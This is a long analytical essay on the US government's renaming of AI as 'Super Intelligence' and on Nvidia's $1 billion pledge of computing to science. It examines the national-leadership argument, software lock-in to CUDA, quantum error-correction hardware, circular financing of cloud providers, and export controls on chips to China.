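The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older term its best-known definition in *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. A program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats everyone. Bostrom described three forms: a mind that works like a human one but much faster, a large group of minds that together outperform any existing organisation, and a mind whose thinking is better in kind, as human thinking is better than a chimpanzee's. Much of the book is about whether people could keep control of such a system, so many readers take the word as a warning.

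Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump as rebranding AI "with an existing term of art". AI developers define the term in slightly different ways, but it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

In his statement on the pledge, Huang said Nvidia is "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists". This claim depends heavily on which meaning of the term he intended. In Bostrom's sense, Nvidia would have a machine cleverer than the best human scientists and be giving out access to it. The government's usage implies only that scientists will get AI and computers to run it on.

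The pledge's three uses fit the government's sense of the term, as does the White House's phrase for the companies' contributions, "AI tools and compute credits". The White House described the Genesis Mission at its launch as an effort to "use artificial intelligence (AI) to transform how scientific research is conducted".

Some of Nvidia's customers hope to build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and they use the same kinds of chip. A scientist with donated credits may well use one of their models. But using a model is different from paying to develop superintelligence, and Nvidia has not said that the $1 billion is for that purpose.

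### Reasons for the new name, and objections

Trump tried out the name at the United Nations General Assembly a week before he signed the order, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the old name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order.

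The order itself makes a more serious argument, that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The order's claim fairly describes the best current models, but it is a much less convincing reason to rename the whole field, since the order also applies the new term to spam filters. "Artificial" also ordinarily means made by people, which remains accurate however capable the systems become.

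Politico suggested another motive, describing the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). That is a reporter's interpretation, not a stated aim, though the timing is consistent with it. Technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the same day as the order. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) treats the two as separate.

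The word is an odd choice if the aim was to calm people, because critics of AI already used it for what they fear most. Giella reported that in early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His proposal makes sense if the word has its older meaning, but a reader who knows only the federal meaning would think he wanted to ban all AI, including software that detects card fraud.

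On 23 September Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures for governing SI that could hold back innovation. If SI means AI in general, this is a familiar argument for light regulation. But diplomats who took the term in its older sense, machines more capable than people, would have heard the United States reject joint oversight of such machines.

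California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve SI for language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. If Newsom's order stands and Lieu is right, federal agencies, Congress and the largest state will use different terms for the same technology. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed to the extra work for organisations whose internal AI rules use the existing terms, and Wiley Rein raised the same problem for industry standards and state laws.

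Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Federal agencies have mostly complied with the new terminology, but inconsistently. DOE announced its October awards as advancing "Super Intelligence for science", but Giella counted "AI" in the names of half of the twelve projects listed, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization.

### The argument about national leadership

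Huang ended his statement with a claim about the country: "This is how America turns scientific leadership into industrial leadership". The administration had been making similar claims for a year. The White House order that created the Genesis Mission placed it in "a race for global technology dominance", and another order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), linked leadership in AI to economic and national security. Put together, the argument needs four premises:

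1. A country that leads in science will go on to lead in industry.
2. AI and computing decide who leads in science.
3. The United States is in a race that it could lose.
4. Company pledges add to the country's research capacity.

### Does scientific leadership become industrial leadership?

Public research helps companies invent things. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used quirks in National Institutes of Health budget rules that give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They found that an extra $10 million of funding led to between two and three more patents by companies.

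There is also evidence that the benefits of research start near where it is done. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) found that inventors who cited an earlier patent were more likely to live in the same country, and even the same city, as its inventors than those working on similar technology who did not cite it. People change jobs, talk to each other and start companies near the laboratory where they trained.

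But a lead in research does not guarantee a lead in manufacturing. Engineers at Bell Labs in New Jersey built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. By 2022 China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains*. Shi Zhengrong, who helped start that industry, learned the technology in a university laboratory in Sydney before he founded the manufacturer Suntech in China. China then built its lead through cheap capital, large factories and long-term industrial policy.

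Nvidia's own business only partly supports Huang's claim. The company designs its chips in California and earns enormous profits from them, but it relies on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture them. Scientific leadership seems to help a country's industry without guaranteeing that the production or most of the jobs will be there. Huang's promise of "jobs and opportunity for generations" therefore depends on decisions about investment and manufacturing that a gift of computing to universities doesn't affect.

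### Do AI and computing decide who leads in science?

The case for this premise is mainly about the future. If AI agents take over more of the reasoning in research, a country with more chips can run more of them, and buying computing becomes a bit like hiring scientists. Whether AI already makes research faster is a separate question. The United States has a very large lead in computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

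The United States has most of the world's AI computing, but that has not kept it ahead on the usual measures of published research, where China has been gaining for years. This doesn't show that computing is useless for science, because most of the American machines belong to companies, which use them largely for commercial models. If anything, that is a reason to open more of the machines to researchers.

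AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, is the best-known success of AI in science, and it needed surprisingly little computing. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that training the final model took about eleven days on 128 processor cores of Google's own AI chips. Development must have taken considerably more computing, but many universities could manage a final run of that size. The laboratory data was scarcer, and more chips could not have replaced the experiments that produced it. Scientists around the world had been adding that data to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971.

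### Could the United States lose a race with China?

In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opened by claiming that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI. The country could still be overtaken, and the press has described a race, as in Lilly's (2026) headline, *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*. How close that race appears depends heavily on how it is measured.

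The figures below come from four sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compares research spending after adjusting for prices. The Nature Index counts articles in selected science and health journals and divides the credit for a joint article among its authors' countries. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* covers AI models and investment, and the supercomputer figures come from Pilz and colleagues.

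| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total research and development spending, 2023 (US = 100) | 100 | 96 |
| Growth in that spending in 2023, after inflation | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Credited articles in Nature Index journals, 2024 | about 22,100 | about 32,100 |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Computing power in sampled AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |

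The spending figures are the best support for the administration's worry. Ten years earlier, China had spent 72 per cent as much as the United States, and if both countries had kept up their 2023 growth rates, China would have moved ahead in 2024. The number of articles also supports the worry. But the United States was well ahead in AI, the field that Nvidia's pledge concerns most directly and perhaps the one where the country least needs help.

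Article counts are a poor measure of research quality, and citations are an imperfect correction. Researchers everywhere tend to cite their compatriots, and Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024), in *Paper Tiger?*, found that this tendency is strongest in China. After adjusting for it, they ranked China fourth in the world by citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The claims that China has already won and that America is safely ahead are therefore equally doubtful.

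China has a policy much like the Genesis Mission. Its science ministry and its main funder of basic research started a programme for AI in science in 2023. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy and lists science and technology first among six areas. The plan calls for large scientific models, shared datasets and research facilities upgraded with AI, much as Trump's order did three months later. The Communist Party's recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 also call for AI to lead a change in how scientists work.

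The European Union is also promoting AI-driven research, on a smaller budget. The European Commission published *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* on 8 October 2025, exactly a year before Nvidia's announcement. The strategy centres on RAISE, a "virtual institute" meant to pool computing, data and researchers from existing institutions.

| | United States | China | European Union |
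|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy | Genesis Mission | AI Plus initiative | Strategy for AI in Science |
| Launched | November 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| What it is meant to build | One secure platform for laboratories' computers, data and robots | Scientific models, shared data, upgraded facilities | A virtual institute that pools existing resources |
| Announced money | More than $5 billion from agencies, $2.4 billion from companies | No single total for science | €107 million for the RAISE pilot, €600 million for access to computing |

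These sums can't be ranked precisely because they cover different periods and the American one includes credits, but three of the world's largest research funders adopted similar plans within four months. That is evidence of competition, and it also means the Genesis Mission alone gives the United States no lasting advantage in research methods.

The word "race" also fits most research poorly, because there is no finish line and a country that comes second to a discovery can usually read about it the same week. A few cases do have a winner and losers, such as a patent or a military technology that one side must not get first. Neither Trump nor Huang has said what losing would mean, or which of the measures above would show it.

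### Do company pledges add to national capacity?

Companies own most AI supercomputing power. In the sample that Pilz and colleagues studied, the corporate share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. If Nvidia and the others open part of it to scientists who could not have afforded it, more research gets done in the United States. The difference could be large for a university group with no GPUs of its own.

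It is less clear that the pledge adds to the country's total computing. Credits don't build data centres, so when the existing ones are full, the pledge only moves computing from business to science. That may be a good trade, but the country gains computing only if the companies build machines they would not otherwise have built, or if scientists use hours that would have stood idle. Nvidia has published no evidence of either.

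Nvidia's pledge is also small. At $200 million a year, it equals about 0.03 per cent of the roughly $700 billion that American businesses spend annually on research and development. If federal research budgets shrink at the same time, the pledge may replace capacity instead of adding to it. Nvidia also sells chips to laboratories in Europe and Asia, within the limits of export controls, so its business strengthens America's scientific competitors as well as American universities.

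### Science across borders

Even if all four premises were true, it would be odd to treat another country's discoveries as America's loss. About 40 per cent of American science and engineering articles in 2022 had a co-author abroad, according to official US statistics from the National Science Board. The most frequent partner country was China. The EU supports international collaboration through its funding by letting scientists in Britain and Switzerland apply to its main research programme, although neither country is a member.

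The benefits of research also cross borders. The biochemist Akira Endo discovered the first statin in Tokyo in the 1970s, and the American company Merck brought the first commercial statin to market in 1987. Millions of Americans have since taken statins to lower their cholesterol, and Japan's lead did not reduce the benefit to them. AlphaFold is hard to assign to one country, because an American-owned company developed it in London using data from around the world. The company then released more than 200 million predicted protein structures for anyone to use.

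A defender of the leadership argument can accept all this and reply that profits, skilled jobs and military uses spread less freely than knowledge. That reply is convincing for some materials. In *Managing Critical Isotopes* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that 65 American nuclear reactors depended on China and Russia for lithium-7, which helps to keep their cooling systems from corroding. The chemistry of lithium isotope separation was well known, but the United States had stopped doing it. The Northwestern team is now using Genesis Mission money to look for a cleaner way to resume it.

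## What does Nvidia gain commercially?

Huang presented the pledge as a benefit to the country, but it could also bring Nvidia business. Scientists who get free computing may keep using Nvidia's software, laboratories may buy its machines, quantum computers may need its chips, and cloud providers may spend their support on GPUs. Nvidia has not given any of these as a reason for the pledge, so linking them to the $1 billion is an inference. Lilly nearly made that inference the day after the announcement, describing Nvidia as "bankrolling the public research infrastructure" that runs on the hardware it sells.

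### Software dependence

Suppose a university chemistry group gets three years of free time on Nvidia GPUs and uses it to write a simulation program. Its students write the core in CUDA and use Nvidia's libraries of ready-made routines, such as cuBLAS for matrix algebra and cuFFT for breaking signals into frequencies. They then tune the program to the chip, for example by arranging calculations in batches of 32, because an Nvidia GPU executes 32 threads together. When the free time runs out, the group wants to buy a small cluster. AMD's chips may be cheaper, but the program won't run on them as written.

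Programmers can convert CUDA code to run on AMD's GPUs. AMD offers a programming language called HIP that copies CUDA closely, so many of the changes are only to names. For example, the command "cudaMalloc", which reserves memory, becomes "hipMalloc". A free tool makes these replacements automatically. The programmer then has to swap Nvidia's libraries for AMD's, check that the answers are still right, and tune the program again. AMD's data-centre GPUs execute threads in batches of 64, so code that assumes Nvidia's 32 may run slowly or give wrong results. Testing and tuning usually take much longer than the translation.

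Whether converting a CUDA program to run on a rival's machines pays off depends on how much hardware the buyer needs. If conversion costs $100,000 in a programmer's time and the rival's machines are 20 per cent cheaper, a group with $300,000 to spend would save $60,000 on hardware but end up $40,000 worse off. A national laboratory with $300 million to spend would save $60 million, enough to convert 600 such programs. Small university groups are therefore likely to depend most on CUDA, and free computing makes the most difference to them.

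Nvidia's licence adds a smaller obstacle by forbidding the reverse-engineering of its CUDA tools' compiled output to run it on other companies' chips. Scientists can still convert their own source code, but the rule discourages software that would run compiled CUDA programs unchanged on those chips.

Students also take what they learn to their employers. In 2007 David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, taught a course on GPU programming at the University of Illinois with the computer engineer Wen-mei Hwu. They turned the course into a widely used textbook based on CUDA. A company that hires graduates of such courses has a reason to buy the hardware they already know.

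The best example of research creating a market for Nvidia came from the University of Toronto. In 2012 a graduate student, Alex Krizhevsky, wrote CUDA code to train an image-recognition network called AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google soon bought the company Krizhevsky had formed with his supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, and the rest of the industry took up GPUs for AI. The two cards cost only about a thousand dollars but helped create a much larger market, so Nvidia has good reason to want its chips in university laboratories even when the sales are trivial. But AlexNet is an extreme case. Employers also choose Nvidia for its speed and its range of software, and it's hard to tell how many would have bought another company's chips if their staff had trained on them.

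Many scientists build AI models without ever writing CUDA. They use PyTorch, a free framework that runs on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so they can often switch between the two with few changes to their own code.

DOE has also shown that large laboratories can change supplier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used Nvidia GPUs in its Summit supercomputer and AMD's in the next one, Frontier. DOE's two other exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, don't use Nvidia GPUs either. Aurora has Intel's chips and El Capitan has AMD's. To prepare for the three machines, DOE ran the Exascale Computing Project, which cost about $1.8 billion over seven years. That money paid for much more than converting existing code, including new scientific applications. Many of the project's teams used Kokkos or RAJA, software layers that let programmers write a calculation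 once and compile it for several makes of chip. The laboratories now have code and staff that can move between suppliers, which a six-person chemistry group usually lacks.

AI may make converting CUDA code much cheaper for everyone. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies plan to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to speed up work on ROCm, AMD's alternative to CUDA. AI is well suited to converting code because the new program's results can be checked against the original's. If a small group could have its program converted and checked for a few hundred dollars, donated GPU time would tie it to Nvidia much less. The cost could easily fall that far within the five years of the pledge.

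### Earlier gifts to universities

The closest precedent is a $70 million project to build an AI supercomputer at the University of Florida, announced in 2020. Chris Malachowsky, who co-founded Nvidia and studied at the university, gave $25 million. Nvidia contributed $25 million in hardware, software, training and services, and the university paid $20 million. The machine had 1,120 Nvidia GPUs, and the university used it for research and to add AI courses across its degree programmes.

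About five years later, the university replaced that machine with 63 of Nvidia's newer DGX B200 computers for about $24 million, almost as much as Nvidia's original gift. The purchase is consistent with the idea that gifts lead to sales, but it doesn't prove it. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips, so the university might have bought from it anyway.

Nvidia made a more recent gift to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to an Ai2 project to build open AI models for scientists, which Ai2 publishes with their training data and code. Nvidia's share consists of its own computers and software.

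Nvidia gains if scientists around the country adapt models that Ai2 developed and tested on Nvidia's chips. This advantage is limited because anyone can run the published code on AMD's hardware. The new pledge may work the same way as this project, with Nvidia supplying equipment, the government supplying most of the money to pay people, and a research institute deciding what to build.

### Sales to the national laboratories

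Nvidia was selling to the Department of Energy long before the pledge. It says it supports seven new systems at two laboratories, which appear to be five at Argonne and two at Los Alamos. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* covers the first five, and the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) covers the other two.

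| System | Laboratory | Nvidia chips | Nvidia's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | Oracle |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | Oracle |
| Minerva | Argonne | Number not given | World Wide Technology |
| Janus | Argonne | Number not given | Hewlett Packard Enterprise |
| Tara | Argonne | Number not given | None named |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Vera Rubin platform, number not given | Hewlett Packard Enterprise |
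| Vision | Los Alamos | Vera Rubin platform, number not given | Hewlett Packard Enterprise |

Solstice and Equinox are meant for training large AI models. Minerva and Tara will mostly run existing models, and Janus is for teaching people to use AI and supercomputers.

It is hard to find out who pays for the two largest machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", but gives no price or division of the cost and names no owner. NVIDIA's release (2025) calls Solstice a "Bold US Investment" of 100,000 GPUs, which doesn't make clear whether the money is public or private.

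In October 2025, a DOE official told Reuters that DOE would host a similar pair of AMD machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing time. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that Argonne asked companies in July 2026 for ideas about a national AI supercomputing centre with 100,000 GPUs. The laboratory wants private investors to provide most of the money, and Nvidia has signed on as an anchor partner. The GPU count matches Solstice's, so this may be the same machine or its successor.

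If Solstice follows this model, Oracle or an investor would probably buy the GPUs, and the government would contribute the site, the power supply and the scientists. Oracle could then use or rent out its share of the computing. Nvidia would still make a sale, and a bigger one than DOE could easily pay for from its own budget. Scientists would have to share the machine with its private owner, which they don't do on DOE's existing supercomputers.

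In 2024 Huang put the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, the 110,000 GPUs in the two Oracle machines would cost $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion, roughly three to four times the whole pledge. This estimate is rough because Oracle surely negotiates discounts, and a complete system also needs networking equipment, much of which Nvidia sells as well.

The sales also reinforce dependence on Nvidia's software. DOE expects scientists to train models on Solstice and Equinox with Megatron-Core and run them with TensorRT, both Nvidia products. Paul Kearns, Argonne's director, said the laboratory was working with Oracle and Nvidia to prepare "thousands of researchers" for the machines. Some of those researchers will presumably also apply for the pledge's computing time, and will already know how to use it.

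None of this depends on the 2026 pledge, since DOE announced the Argonne machines a year earlier. At most, the pledge might help Nvidia win later contracts, but there's no public evidence that DOE considers donations when it buys computers.

### AMD wants the same scientists

AMD pledged $500 million on the same day that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, and it has a strong position in the laboratories. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, judged the two companies about level in June. Nvidia is far ahead in the commercial AI market, however.

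AMD also supplied the Genesis Mission's first supercomputer, Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lux uses AMD's MI355X GPUs. A larger machine, Discovery, will follow with the newer MI430X, according to a South Korean technology site (황, 2026, *AMD, 앤트로픽과 2GW AI 인프라 구축⋯美 슈퍼컴퓨터 시장도 확대*).

This competition gives Nvidia a defensive reason to donate. A scientist who gets free time on Lux has to adapt her code to run on AMD's chips, and can then buy from either company. These users are worth more to AMD than to Nvidia, because AMD's main weakness is that so much software was written for CUDA first. Nvidia can reduce the number of scientists who adapt their code by offering free time on the hardware they already use.

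The two chipmakers may also have made their pledges simply because the White House was collecting promises from eleven companies for one event, and neither wanted to be missing from the list. Burt suspected that a similar wish for prominence was behind Microsoft's $60 million, which he called a drop in the bucket. Either way, scientists benefit from having two donors, particularly if they write code that runs on both companies' chips.

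### Quantum computing

Nvidia doesn't sell quantum processors. It sells the ordinary, or "classical", computers that a quantum machine needs beside it.

The main reason is error correction. Today's quantum computers typically make an error every few hundred to few thousand operations (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*). Engineers can't find the errors by reading the qubits directly, because reading a qubit destroys the information in it. Instead they add extra qubits that check whether groups of neighbouring ones are still consistent with each other. The results form a pattern called a syndrome, which a program called a decoder uses to infer what to correct.

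The machine repeats this cycle for as long as it runs, and the decoder has around 10 microseconds to respond, according to NVIDIA (2026). A signal in an optical fibre travels about two kilometres in that time, so the decoder could be no more than a kilometre away even if the calculation took no time. A laboratory that buys a quantum computer therefore also has to buy a fast classical computer to put next to it.

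Besides GPUs, engineers have run decoders on ordinary processors and on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. In Nvidia's December result, the decoding ran on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 "language processing units" (LPUs) that Nvidia sells for running AI models quickly, and used none of the company's GPUs. (Groq was a rival until December 2025, when Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder.) An LPU follows a schedule fixed in advance down to the clock cycle, so its response time hardly varies. On one family of error-correcting codes, it responded more than a hundred times faster than a GPU.

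Nvidia reported up to five times better accuracy and nearly 14 times the speed of earlier decoders. It also estimated that a useful quantum computer could need over 20 per cent fewer physical qubits, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026). *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an estimate by the quantum company Iceberg Quantum that 1,000 reliable "logical" qubits require 150,000 physical ones. A 20 per cent cut would save 30,000 of those.

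Nvidia plans to sell a combination of processors for use with quantum computers. GPUs learn each quantum chip's pattern of errors and keep the chip calibrated, LPUs do the fast decoding, and an ordinary processor coordinates the work. NVQLink, Nvidia's design for connecting these processors to a quantum computer, works with hardware from several makers. The software, CUDA-Q, includes an open-source part called CUDA-Q Logical, which Fermilab, Sandia National Laboratories and the quantum company IonQ already use. At Fermilab, CUDA-Q Logical cut the time for one design task from five months to three weeks.

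Researchers use the decoding algorithm that Nvidia released in November to test error-correcting codes in simulation, before anyone builds the machine. In Nvidia's example, a calculation fell from 12 weeks to 45 minutes. That is about 2,700 times faster, so the advertised 13,000-fold speedup must come from a more favourable case. With either speedup, a researcher could try several codes in a day instead of four in a year.

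Nvidia has invested in quantum companies with different designs. PsiQuantum makes qubits from light, Quantinuum uses trapped ions, and QuEra, which Nvidia also backed in 2025, uses neutral atoms. Nobody knows which approach will work best, but Nvidia doesn't need to guess if all of them connect to its computers. Its stakes are probably small, because each company raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more from a group of investors. Infleqtion and IonQ are also bringing machines to Nvidia's quantum research centre.

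The collaboration with IBM and Fermilab shows both the opportunity and its limits. Physicists will use the linked machines to study problems such as how neutrinos interact with matter. In a statement published by IBM (2026), Anna Grassellino, Fermilab's chief technology officer, called the collaboration a step towards a future DOE quantum user facility. Such a facility would need classical computers, and Nvidia's would already be in place.

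But IBM has avoided relying on one supplier. In the same month, it launched a similar platform at Oak Ridge that pairs the same quantum processor, the 120-qubit Nighthawk, with AMD's GPUs. IBM, Nvidia and the French company Pasqal have also helped build open-source software for Slurm, the program that schedules jobs on many of the world's supercomputers. The software lets Slurm assign time on any maker's quantum processor, so a laboratory that uses it can change one part of its system without replacing the rest.

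The income is also distant. In January 2025 Huang guessed that very useful quantum computers were 15 to 30 years away, which made quantum companies' shares fall sharply. Two months later he said he had been wrong. Under its Quantum Genesis initiative, DOE now wants a quantum computer good enough for scientific research by 2028. If DOE succeeds, Nvidia could have a new market within the term of its pledge. If Huang's first guess was right, the quantum part of the pledge will earn Nvidia very little for a long time, apart from goodwill and perhaps a profit on its shares.

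### Cloud providers and circular financing

Money that Nvidia gives to a cloud provider can come back to it. Suppose Nvidia gives $10 million to a provider with government customers, and the provider spends it all on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia gets its $10 million back, can report $10 million in revenue, and gives up chips that cost about $2.7 million to make at its late-2025 gross margin. The provider also has more Nvidia hardware to rent out. But if the provider would have bought those GPUs anyway, Nvidia gains no extra sale and is $10 million poorer.

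Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. Their concern centres on "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out GPUs for AI, and involves sums far larger than the pledge. By July 2026 Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, according to a tally by The Information described in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers.

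According to Parekh, a neocloud can borrow most of the price of its GPUs, but lenders usually won't finance all of it, so Nvidia's investment helps fill the gap. Nvidia also promises some landlords that it will pay the rent on a data centre if the tenant can't, and agrees to buy computing capacity from some providers. These promises make lenders more willing to finance the buildings and the Nvidia chips inside them.

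The danger is that sales then depend partly on Nvidia's own support. In the South Korean newspaper article *흔들리는 AI '순환 금융' 생태계*, 이 (2026) identified cloud companies as the weak link, because they borrow heavily to build data centres and rely on demand from a few AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If that demand fell, cloud companies would buy fewer chips just when Nvidia had to honour its guarantees. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, Foroohar (2026) compared the structure to a Jenga tower. Investors were also nervous. In one week of October 2026, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 per cent.

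The worry has a historical basis. Around 2000, the telephone equipment maker Lucent lent billions of dollars to start-ups that bought its products, then took heavy losses when many of them went bankrupt.

Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to financial analysts, saying that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue, that customers typically paid within about two months, and that the companies it had invested in earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia. These are good arguments about the business as it stood then, but they are less reassuring about commitments of $164.5 billion, which is more than Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia may never have to pay out on most of the guarantees, but they give it a stake in its customers' survival that an ordinary supplier doesn't have.

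Such arrangements are also common in the industry. AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which will in turn install up to two gigawatts of AMD's equipment.

The pledge adds almost nothing to this risk. Even if Nvidia gave the entire $1 billion to cloud providers, that would add only about 0.6 per cent to what it had already invested or committed. The circular route matters more to how generous the pledge is, because a dollar that returns as chip revenue costs Nvidia much less than a dollar that pays a postdoctoral researcher.

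### Is research worth this much to Nvidia?

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to researchers, but they can't be a large part of its business. Its revenue in the latest quarter was equivalent to about $463 billion a year. If all 17 national laboratories spent their entire combined budget of $20 billion on Nvidia's products, its revenue would rise by about 4 per cent.

A company that only wanted more revenue next year would therefore focus on almost any other customer first. Laboratories are also demanding buyers, with expert staff, a choice of suppliers and long experience of converting code. This is the best argument against a commercial explanation of the pledge, and it is convincing for direct sales to the laboratories.

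The evidence is weaker for the indirect gains, because the pledge is so small relative to Nvidia's revenue. If it costs Nvidia the full $200 million a year, the company would need about $270 million in additional annual sales to cover it, at a gross margin of about 73 per cent. That is 0.06 per cent of its revenue. A few start-ups founded by scientists who trained on donated GPUs could bring in that much, as could one mid-sized data centre built with Nvidia chips instead of AMD's. Nobody outside the company could detect an effect that small in its accounts, and Nvidia itself would probably struggle to trace it to the pledge.

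## What does Nvidia gain politically?

Scientists are minor customers for Nvidia, but in autumn 2026 the federal government controlled several decisions worth billions of dollars to the company. Officials decided which chips it could sell to China, which tariffs applied to its products, whether to bring an antitrust case and how to respond to smuggling of its chips. The pledge gave Huang a prominent place at a White House event and probably earned some goodwill. There is no public evidence that Nvidia received a favorable decision in return. In the two months after the pledge, the administration tightened export controls and also helped Huang get his job back.

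### Permission to sell to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to stop Chinese companies from getting the compute to build the most capable models. The rules have changed often. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how, in April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and allowed them again three months later. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

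In December 2025 Trump went further and approved the H200, a much more powerful chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, in return for a 25 per cent share. The government collects its share as a tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Taxing the chips as imports helps legally because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

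Nvidia needed Beijing's permission as well as Washington's to get the chips into China. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of its revenue. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government received about $600 million from that quarter's sales, three times the average annual value of Nvidia's science pledge.

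The possible Chinese market is much larger. China accounted for 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending in January 2025, and the same share of its current sales would be about $60 billion a year. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

The rules became stricter in November. A new regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, took effect on 19 November. It deals mainly with remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in another country instead of importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes three changes that matter to Nvidia:

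- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except in deals with qualifying American companies.
- The bureau formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

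"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. A large AI data centre has tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia had campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule, so the third change was welcome, but the government had already stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. The new limits will probably affect Nvidia's sales more.

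### Tariffs, antitrust and smuggling

Nvidia relies on factories abroad, mostly in Taiwan, so import tariffs could cost it a great deal. The January 2026 proclamation set a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those imported for American data centres. Without the exemption, $10 billion of imported equipment would incur $2.5 billion in tariffs, two and a half times the pledge, although Nvidia could pass some of that on to customers.

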